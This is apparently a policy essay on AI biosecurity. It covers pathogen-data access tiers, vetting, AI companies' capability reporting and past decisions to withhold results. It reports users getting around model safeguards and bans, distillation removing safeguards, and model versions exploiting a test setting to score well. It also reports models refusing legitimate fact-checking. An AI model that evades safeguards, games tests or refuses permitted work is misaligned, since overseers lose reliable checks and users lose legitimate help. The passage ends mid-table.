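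The proposal depends on the idea that a model needs closely related data to become good at a dangerous task, and some evidence supports this. Models trained without viral data do worse on viral tasks, and some of the proposal's authors found that additional viral data improved a model's predictions about viruses it had not seen. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences, without laboratory measurements of its behaviour. If models get much better at this, level 1 data could be enough to produce the abilities that levels 3 and 4 are meant to prevent, and the levels would need to be redrawn.

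The controls would apply only to new data, so they would protect little at first and more as new measurements surpassed the old ones. This is a weakness, but trying to recall data that are already public and have been copied would achieve even less.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the restricted set to be small because they value free expression and because open data speed up research and let scientists check one another's work. Narrow, precise definitions would also be easier to follow, and scientists would spend less time arguing about which rules apply to them. Restricting a few data sets might even allow more openness elsewhere, because developers would have less reason to keep a model private if the data needed to make it dangerous were hard to obtain.

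They propose an independent US Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to run the system. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a trained committee would check the classification by a guaranteed date. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover people with federal grants and also private companies, which most existing American policy leaves out.

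More people support the levels than have adopted them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. The article in *Science* makes a narrower claim, that these researchers endorsed an appeal to stop people from using AI for harm such as bioweapons development. It called for controls on access to data, and the framework then expanded on that appeal. Jaime Yassif of NTI also favours controlling access to the riskiest data, but says experts still have to work out which data are riskiest.

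No government or major funder seems to have adopted the levels by December 2026. The Trump administration has been moving in another direction with the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on very large scientific data sets. Published criticism has mostly concerned how the levels would work in practice, and there is little sign of organised opposition.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, illustrates that criticism by considering how the levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But when scientists released the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, officials had confirmed only about 40 cases, and it was not obvious that the outbreak would be significant. A new genome would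 probably count as level 1 data, so an automated system could approve most requests within minutes. A safer rule would exempt the genome of any newly discovered human pathogen for the first few months, unless the board objected.

### NTI's options for design tools

NTI has made a similar proposal for biological design tools. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) describes a range of options between "fully open" and "fully closed" models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) matches some of these options to four levels of risk and distinguishes people who download the whole model from people who use a hosted version.

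| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same people, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | The same people, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it |

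A model that predicts whether two proteins will stick together would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and checked against new laboratory data on their variants, would be at level 4.

The checks get stricter as the risk rises. For a basic check, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks up the person's institution. To check that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call, ask for official identification and look for scientific publications. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents and speak to a colleague who knows about the work. Even these checks are lighter than those of DNA manufacturers, who often require a signature from an institution's biosafety officer for dangerous orders. The difference makes sense because a design tool supplies only information, and its user still has to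 make the product.

Hosted access is the most useful of these options. A host can notice strange patterns of use and keep its safety filters in place, whereas someone who downloads a model can remove them. Hosting also helps people who lack a powerful computer or programming skills, so a small laboratory may get more from a restricted website than from open code that it can't run. But the host can see what its users are working on. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

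Carter and Butchello also suggest that a developer could release a tool's code and training data but withhold the trained model, if most people couldn't afford to retrain it. This won't work for tools that are cheap to train. In the rebuilding experiment described earlier, AI agents with the training data matched some tools at very little cost.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that developers should concentrate on checking users, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do and so a filter can't recognise every dangerous design. It proposes three tiers of checks modelled on those banks use against money laundering.

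Some organisations already use controlled access or are preparing to. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with a noncommercial affiliation can download the trained model. CEPI, which funds vaccine development for epidemics, is building controlled access into its AI platform. It has promised to make access equitable but is still working out the details.

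### Experience with health data

Researchers have used restricted health data for many years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to genetic and medical records from many studies, mainly to protect patients' privacy. At ImmPort, an immunology database, people who want controlled data must verify their identity, submit a request for federal employees to review, and sign an agreement. The IBBIS process is much like this, so most biologists would find it familiar.

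Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on access requests, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary or unexplained decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal for pathogen data.

Compliance depends largely on trust. NIH requires users to attest that their institution meets a detailed American computer security standard, or an international equivalent if they work abroad and can't meet the American one. Meeting either standard is a serious demand for a small institution. NIH is stricter with the databases, which can use a lighter security standard only with NIH approval and an examination by an independent assessor.

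The main lesson from health data is to avoid downloads where possible. With dbGaP, NIH's older archive of genetic studies, users download the data after approval. *How is the risk of data being used improperly reduced*, from a newer platform called BDC, explains that nobody can then directly control or monitor what they do with it. BDC lets people analyse the data only on its own computers and logs everything they do. The American collection of COVID-19 patient records has similar rules. *Getting & Managing Data Access*, by O'Neil and Deacy, explains that each person must apply separately for each project, and that staff formally review results before the results leave the system. Users also agree to report a leak within two business days.

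These platforms show that thousands of scientists can work under such rules, but checking results would be harder in biology. People who check health research mainly look for details that could identify a patient, such as a table row that describes one person. With pathogen data, the most useful result may also be the most dangerous, and checkers have no reliable test for which new designs are harmful. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop users from taking out models trained on the most hazardous data. This would remove one difficult judgement but also prevent vaccine researchers from using those models anywhere else.

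Restrictions on health data may also grow soon. FABBS (2026), an association of scientific societies, commented in March on a draft NIH policy that would apply to nearly all NIH-supported research producing human data. The draft lists 11 types of data for controlled access. Anyone who promises that pathogen rules will stay narrow should write the limits into the rules, because later officials may have other priorities.

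### Who counts as legitimate

Almost everyone who applies to these schemes will be honest, so most of the people that even a good committee refuses will be honest too. Suppose 1,000 people apply, two of them intend harm, and the committee catches 80% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. On average, it will refuse about 50 honest people and 1.6 malicious ones, so 97% of its refusals will be mistakes. The chance that at least one of the two malicious applicants gets through is 36% (1 − 0.8²).

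This is a strong reason to explain refusals and let applicants reply, as IBBIS does. An explanation may help an impostor write a better application, but the committee can keep a few of its checks secret and still tell an honest applicant which document is missing.

Vetting mistakes will affect some applicants more than others. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-known, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new institute in Malawi may have few publications and no institutional email address, while an impostor at a famous university may have many publications and an institutional address. Several of the people they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decision. A committee could accept a reference from a health ministry or a recognised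 local scientist instead of a list of publications.

Affiliation is weak evidence of good intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died before any trial. A scientist in his position would pass every identity and affiliation check in this section. Vetting is still worthwhile because it can exclude outsiders with no plausible reason to apply, but it does much less to stop experts who turn malicious.

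### Insiders and copied files

Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubts that tiered access can work once the owner has shared a file. "Once anybody gets access to it, it’s out of your control," he said, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025). He added that some products, such as a complete biological design system, are hard to share in stages because a person either has the system or doesn't.

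The risk of a leak grows with the number of users and the number of years. Suppose that 40 people have copies of a file, and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it, through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is:

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 87%

If the users work on a secure platform that cuts that risk to a tenth, the chance falls to 18%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that a permanent scheme can't rely on everyone keeping a promise forever, and a non-disclosure agreement mainly influences people who care about being sued.

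Stewards can also reduce the danger by setting a date for users to delete their copies and by giving each project only the data it needs. They can put a different hidden mark in each copy, which helps to trace a leak and may discourage one, though Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such marks are still hard to preserve when someone edits the data. They also suggest planting convincing but biologically impossible decoys, so that the steward is alerted if anyone uses one. A badly designed decoy might waste honest researchers' time.

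Controlled access can be worthwhile even if a leak is likely. Keeping a file private for six years gives defenders six more years than publishing it immediately would, and a leaked file may still reach fewer people than an open one. That is probably good enough for the Paraphrase Project's data, but an 18% chance of a leak is far too high for a method that could start a pandemic. The holder of such a method should keep the material in one place, let very few people see it, and share only what each defender needs.

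### Small laboratories and running costs

Carter and Butchello describe a small, unnamed international organisation whose plans closely match the IBBIS scheme. It had already spent staff time designing the process and expected to spend more checking each applicant. It also expected legal fees for user agreements and advice on export controls. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello they could manage all this with their existing staff and computers. University groups often can't, partly because the student who built a tool may leave a year later.

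An endowment solves the problem for only a few rich holders. If a scheme costs $100,000 a year and its endowment pays out 4% a year, the holder needs $2.5 million. Microsoft can afford that, but hardly any university laboratory could raise it for one paper. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* expresses doubt that controlled access will be widely adopted in the university laboratories that develop many of the newest models, partly because they would have to pay to host a service for years.

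The usual proposal is for outside funders to pay. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who control access responsibly. Both ideas are good, but laboratories in poorer countries should pay no fees, because otherwise the platform will exclude people the committee has approved. Funders should also account for the cost of reviewing applications, which is harder to cover with a single grant than the cost of computers because reviewers need salaries every year.

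### One steward or several

If many journals shared one steward, they would split these costs, and scientists could go through vetting once instead of once per paper. The steward could also notice when someone requests pieces of five studies that look harmless separately but would be dangerous together. Five separate stewards would probably miss this.

But a single steward would be an obvious target for hackers and spies, and one committee's attitude to risk would affect the whole field. The steward would also have to obey the laws of the countries where it works, and material from American authors might need an export licence before it could go to some foreign scientists. Governments may not trust a steward in a rival country. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some international users could find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government.

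Even agencies within one country can struggle to agree on common rules. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes replacing American agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered framework.

When several stewards can each grant access, an impostor can keep applying until one approves, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse. If each of five stewards has an independent 5% chance of approving the impostor, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The stewards could reduce this risk by sharing records of refusals, as long as applicants can see and correct their own records.

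The best arrangement is probably a few regional stewards with the same basic vetting rules. Each could accept the others' checks for low-risk material, so a scientist approved in Nairobi wouldn't have to be vetted again in Geneva. For high-risk material, the steward that holds it should decide for itself who gets access, and other stewards shouldn't keep copies. Journals could then accept any steward that follows the rules, publishes its figures and has a successor ready.

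## How AI companies report dangerous biological capabilities

The access schemes described so far protect a particular file or data set. An AI company has a harder problem, because its model can produce new hazardous biological information whenever someone asks. Companies therefore test their models before release and must then decide how much of the results to publish.

An AI company holds nearly all the evidence about its model's dangerous capabilities and makes money from the model. If it reports a dangerous capability, it may have to delay a launch or pay for stricter safeguards. But an alarming report can also advertise how capable the model is, or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The company could thus have a commercial reason to understate the danger or to exaggerate it. Legal reporting duties are limited, so companies still decide most of what the public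 learns.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is the leading AI developers' industry association. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers by who can see it. The public tier is open to anyone. The trusted tier is for selected government agencies, researchers, suppliers and other AI developers. The private tier is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, mainly the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

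An asterisk marks the items whose tier can change with the result of the test.

| Tier | Item | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it clearly |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and perhaps the sub-field |
| Public | Outline of the methods | Give the type of test and one sample question without its hazardous details |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Publish in full |
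| Public | Participants | Describe their training in biology and experience with AI |
| Public | Models tested* | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| Public | Example tasks* | Publish only harmless ones |
| Public | Method of analysis* | Explain how the testers calculated the results |
| Public | Main findings* | Give overall accuracy, human scores and the level of risk |
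| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Publish in full |
| Public | Limitations | Admit problems such as small samples or bias |
| Trusted | Full threat models* | Share who might do what, but keep the most severe threats mostly private |
| Trusted | Detailed methods | Share sensitive or proprietary test materials |
| Trusted | Detailed analysis* | Explain what the results imply about real risks |
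| Trusted | Model enhancements* | Explain how testers improved the model's performance |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | Tell only people who can act on them |
| Private | Training data | Keep back the data that made the model better at biology tests |
| Private | Private data sets | Share test sets only with developers, evaluators or security officials |

Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk. Footnotes add further exceptions that let a company keep the sub-field private or describe the participants only vaguely if the results are worrying.

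Some experts told the Forum that a company should publish more when it claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the models that pose the most danger.

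The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It says a company should name a tested model that is already public, partly so that outside security experts can help, but should not name one with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A public model can have such a weakness. In that case, the company should first tell the developer and a few outside experts, then name the model once the weakness is fixed.

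A company may share a specific vulnerability more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as the Forum's example of 12 months. That is about four times the usual deadline for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and it gives a company ample time to fix a hosted model. If people have already downloaded copies of the model, waiting 12 months may not make publication any safer.

The Forum's members and advisers disagreed most clearly about model enhancements, such as extra training or software that lets a model use tools. Many experts wanted companies to publish how they enhanced a model for testing, since nobody can interpret or repeat the test without that information. Others worried that these details would show people who want to misuse a model how to get more from it. The Forum put the details in the trusted tier because there was no consensus, but suggested that companies could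 publish the hours they spent or the general approach.

That compromise is worth adopting, because half-hearted testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability and that testers never raise a false alarm. If the testers find the capability in 90% of the dangerous models, they clear 82 models, including two dangerous ones. If they find it in only half, they clear 90, including ten dangerous ones. The public reads the same reassuring verdict in both cases, but it is wrong for about 2% of the cleared models in the first and 11% in the second.

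### Thresholds, scores and verdicts

The three companies set thresholds in advance and tighten their safeguards when a model reaches one.

| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Critical: it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
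| Anthropic | CB-1: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | CB-2: it could replace the rare expertise that a team would need for a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level: the risk is significant enough to need assessment and some safeguards | Critical Capability Level: the model could give attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm |

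OpenAI publishes many of its test scores. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model in September, classes Astra as High in biology but not Critical. Four tests are relevant to the High threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated the model's scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
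|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three thresholds on the adjusted scores, but only two on the raw ones. The difference comes from the know-how test, where Astra got 38 of 60 questions right and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or avoided them. Leaving those 16 out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. Because OpenAI published both scores, an outsider can check that its verdict doesn't depend on assuming Astra would have answered all 16 correctly.

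The evidence on the Critical threshold is harder to interpret. Astra fell short on all four current tests, in which a model predicts things like how a change to a protein affects its function. It came closest on a test about the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI introduced the other three tests with this model, using unpublished laboratory data, and set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says the thresholds were difficult to choose and expects to change them. A score just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety, though Astra scored well below the thresholds on the three new tests.

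OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in a test it is retiring. The test asked models to pick the working designs from groups of five without telling them how many worked. Some unfinished versions of the model learned from the name of a computer setting that only one design in each group worked. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from the scores.

Anthropic reports its results across several documents. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers attempts by experts to get dangerous help, two trials of how much the model helped people, and automated tests for both thresholds. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the models had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

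Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a redacted assessment of risks across its models, explains changes to its redactions, its outside review, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more. But if its models are approaching the threshold, it should publish the old wording beside the new and report how its best model would do under each. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold only because the company changed it.

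Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards. Its safety page, which lists changes to its framework up to April 2026, points to a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. That report describes threat scenarios only in general terms. To estimate harm, the company drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it calls the estimates "highly uncertain".

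The April revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept a section on disclosures and made two main changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, reports that the company now responds to some risks before they become critical and has raised its security standard to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Both could reduce danger, but they don't give outsiders more results to check.

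Scores are easier to check than verdicts, but they may not measure the danger well. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this question after Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a review of the field in September, with this question as its main subject. In the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier, AI did not significantly raise beginners' overall success, although models already did well on written tests of laboratory problems. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its view of Astra. A company should therefore publish the score and explain why it led to the verdict.

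### Fuller access for vetted biologists

Companies can also stage a model's release by giving vetted users access to more of its abilities. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking. Biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic recently expanded. According to the online digest *OpenAI's Week*, OpenAI has a similar arrangement for American businesses that pass checks on their governance and purpose.

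As with other hosted tools, the company can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can't take back answers the user has already saved.

The restrictions on everyone else can hinder honest researchers. Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the review. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the work by hand. In August, Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by making Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

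For the remaining areas, vetted access is better than refusing everybody or trusting everybody, provided small and foreign laboratories can realistically get access. As with the IBBIS scheme, outsiders need annual figures to judge how well the vetting works.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

AI companies also learn about biological risks by watching how people use their models, and must decide how much to disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish this kind of evidence about its own platform.

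| Case | The user's work | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virus research planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the first requests, but Claude later gave editorial help with the research |
| 2 | Several weeks of planning for virus research | Only weaker models helped, mostly with routine tasks |
| 3 | A grant application for virus research | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
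| 4 | A collection of toxins and a system for designing medicines from them | Helped, mostly without interference from the filters |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped, mostly without interference from the filters |

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said that the people involved were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that naming them could endanger them. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, but it named the virus in the first case and the type of virus in the next two. Checking the final text against a list of intended removals could catch this kind of mismatch.

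Anthropic staged the disclosure by audience, sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate and releasing the redacted cases to the public. According to Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, at least two outside specialists reviewed the report before publication. They were Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

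Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and said that some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many had this potential.

Specialists drew very different conclusions from the five cases. Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Monarez thought they supported concerns that malicious users were covertly seeking help from AI. But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The viruses already threaten public health in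 parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes, including American ones, also do research to protect their own troops.

The users had hidden their locations, which could suggest secrecy about a weapon. Koblentz thought they might simply be scientists who wanted the best tools available. Another specialist, who asked Gounder not to name them, also thought the users could be legitimate researchers getting around a block on their country. This is plausible because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in those countries, so even a vaccine researcher there would have to break its rules to use it.

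Other critics were more concerned about relying on Anthropic at all. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing the cases, but said both were voluntary. Representative Greg Casar also complained about depending on companies to block weapons of mass destruction, according to Common Dreams.

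Anthropic was right to publish. Governments and other developers learned that scientists at state institutions were seeking out restricted models, and the public version contained no usable procedure. But the evidence doesn't establish that anyone was building a weapon, and it only partly supports Anthropic's claim that its filters are robust in the areas they are designed to cover. In the first case, the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban, and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude also helped with later stages of the same research.

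Anthropic, which runs programmes for trusted users, concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to provide advanced biological capabilities. This may well be correct, but the five cases can't prove it. Several of the scientists worked in credible institutions and might have passed an affiliation check in a permitted country.

The company could release more information without naming anyone by asking several outside experts to assess all 35 efforts independently, then publishing how many each expert found worrying. Experts often disagree about borderline projects, so the range of their counts would be more informative than one company's choice of five.

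### A study that published its own attention hazard

Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities faced a similar decision with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and worked through written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer computing task, with or without AI.

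The tasks came from eight sets, and some allowed up to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer for novices with and without AI. Novices with AI also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. They often did worse than the AI models working alone, which suggests they weren't using the models as effectively as they could.

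A second widely repeated number is that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, according to the summary of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. But the detailed results describe these participants as giving no indication of difficulty, so the figure could include people who never mentioned the safeguards as well as those who found them easy to get past.

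The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were using AI, a few found some of the questions online, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for one task. They also gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, on which AI made no significant difference. The main result still holds, because the AI group did better on the other seven sets, often by a wide margin.

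The researchers decided that warning the people who design safeguards justified the risk of drawing attention to the danger. They reported combined results and left out any operational or instructional detail that could help someone misuse biology.

Publishing was a good decision. Anyone with a chatbot could have discovered that chatbots answer biology questions well, so secrecy would have protected little. The models that made the greatest difference also ran on their developers' computers, where safeguards could be improved. A private warning might have reached those companies, but it would have put less pressure on them to act. The case for publication would have been much weaker if the main finding had been a specific way to bypass a safeguard.

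The Frontier Model Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted groups or keep them private. The researchers published their time limits, group sizes and mistakes, which help readers judge the result and are of little use to someone planning harm. Keeping all detailed methods private would hide such information too.

### What outside reviewers can add

A redaction can protect the public, but it can also hide a small sample or a test that staff stopped too early, and readers can't tell whether it does. Outside reviewers who see the full evidence can help by repeating the tests and judging whether the company's argument follows from the results.

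SecureBio tested versions of Astra before release, with OpenAI's production filters switched off for the capability tests. It measured a score of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions the model refused. OpenAI measured 55.8% before adjusting for refusals and 63.1% after. The model versions and methods differed slightly, but SecureBio's result supports OpenAI's.

In a test of whether a model could get past DNA screening, one of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full marks. SecureBio's experts then doubted whether the plan would be efficient and reliable enough to work, which the score alone would not have shown. OpenAI published the score and the doubts without the plan. This gives officials a reason to ask for a private briefing, while someone planning misuse learns little except that the model is improving.

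METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the second kind of review for the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, so its findings don't directly concern biology. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A biology report could have the same weaknesses, and a public summary might not reveal them.

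Reviewers also need enough time. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but could not finish testing the model as an agent. OpenAI disclosed this limitation; otherwise, readers might have mistaken a partial review for full approval.

A reviewer with full access can still depend on the company, which usually chooses the reviewers, decides when they start and may hire them again. Reviewers may also have to keep the most important evidence secret, so readers have to trust them as well as the company. The advance reviewers of Anthropic's September report did not settle what its cases meant, and one of them described the evidence more strongly than the company had.

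A better arrangement would have several reviewers whom the company doesn't choose, paid from a fund that all the large developers support. They would work separately at first. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. Shared assumptions would make the real figure higher.

The reviewers should publish a short statement with each redacted report, explaining whether the withheld evidence supports the company's verdict, whether any redaction seems to protect the company rather than the public, and what they could not examine. The company could ask them to remove a hazardous detail but should not be able to change their conclusion.

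### Releasing the model itself

When a developer releases a model's weights, it makes a disclosure that it can't recall, and one that includes abilities nobody has tested.

Open release makes weak evidence much easier to expose than a redacted report does, because any qualified researcher can test the model without the developer's permission. But by the time researchers can run these tests, the developer can no longer act on the results.

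Developers should do the hardest tests before release, on the version that a misuser would create. OpenAI ran its tests for the Critical threshold partly on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testing that version of a hosted model shows what might happen if the safeguards failed. People can often remove an open model's refusals with further training, so its developer should assume that it is releasing the helpful-only version too.

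A developer that releases weights also can no longer see what people do with them. Anthropic could report its five cases because the users' requests passed through its systems. If the same scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers, people outside their institution might never have known.

Keeping a model on the company's computers doesn't fully prevent copying, because another developer can train its own model on the first model's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic found that a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of those answers concern biology, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose copying, so outside researchers should test this claim. If they confirm it, companies should account for distillation when they assess the risks of models they host.

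A developer that wants to release a model's weights can first host the model for six months while outside testers look for dangerous abilities and the developer monitors what users try to do. If testing or monitoring reveals a serious problem, the developer can still change the model or keep its weights private. Competitors may gain some ground in those six months, and researchers who need to run the model on their own computers will have to wait. For a model close to a threshold for dangerous biological capabilities, these drawbacks are small compared with mistakenly releasing weights that nobody can recall.

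## How earlier decisions to withhold turned out

Biologists have seldom withheld a result for fear of misuse, so the record is short. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) count only two rulings in the first ten years of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, set up in 2004 to advise on research that could be misused. In 2005 the board quickly backed publication of a study that rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. In 2011 it asked for deep cuts to two papers on bird flu, and scientists still dispute that decision.

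The bird flu papers and three later cases make up most of the public evidence.

| Case | General finding | Who decided | What they held back | For how long | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Altered bird flu viruses could spread between ferrets | The US board advised, and the journals agreed to wait | Both papers, while the board wanted cuts to methods and genetic details | Four to six months after the board's advice | The board changed its mind, and the Dutch government granted a licence |
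| Botulinum toxin, 2013–14 | A toxin seemed to resist every available treatment | The discoverers, with the journal's agreement | The genetic sequence | 14 months | An existing treatment turned out to work |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Scientists had built a relative of smallpox from synthetic DNA | The journal, after a special review | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Drug discovery, 2022 | An AI model for designing medicines could also design poisons | The authors | The designs | More than four years so far | Nothing yet, as far as published sources show |

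### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had got a similar result from a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

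The advisory board read both papers that autumn and recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US government announced this advice on 20 December. The board was unanimous and considered its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, according to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. The government also promised to set up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

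A month later, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It covered work with the altered viruses and experiments that might make the virus spread more easily, so most bird flu research could continue. The pause was separate from the delay to the papers, which came out while it was still in force.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who had worked on the studies and others from countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. The promised system for sharing the details didn't exist, and setting one up would have meant settling who qualified, who would decide, and how recipients around the world would keep the details secret. Export rules in the United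 States and the Netherlands were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). Some people at the meeting also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because both teams had used familiar methods.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 votes to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' views of the Fouchier paper.

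| Question | The 12 who voted to publish | The 6 who voted against |
|---|---|---|
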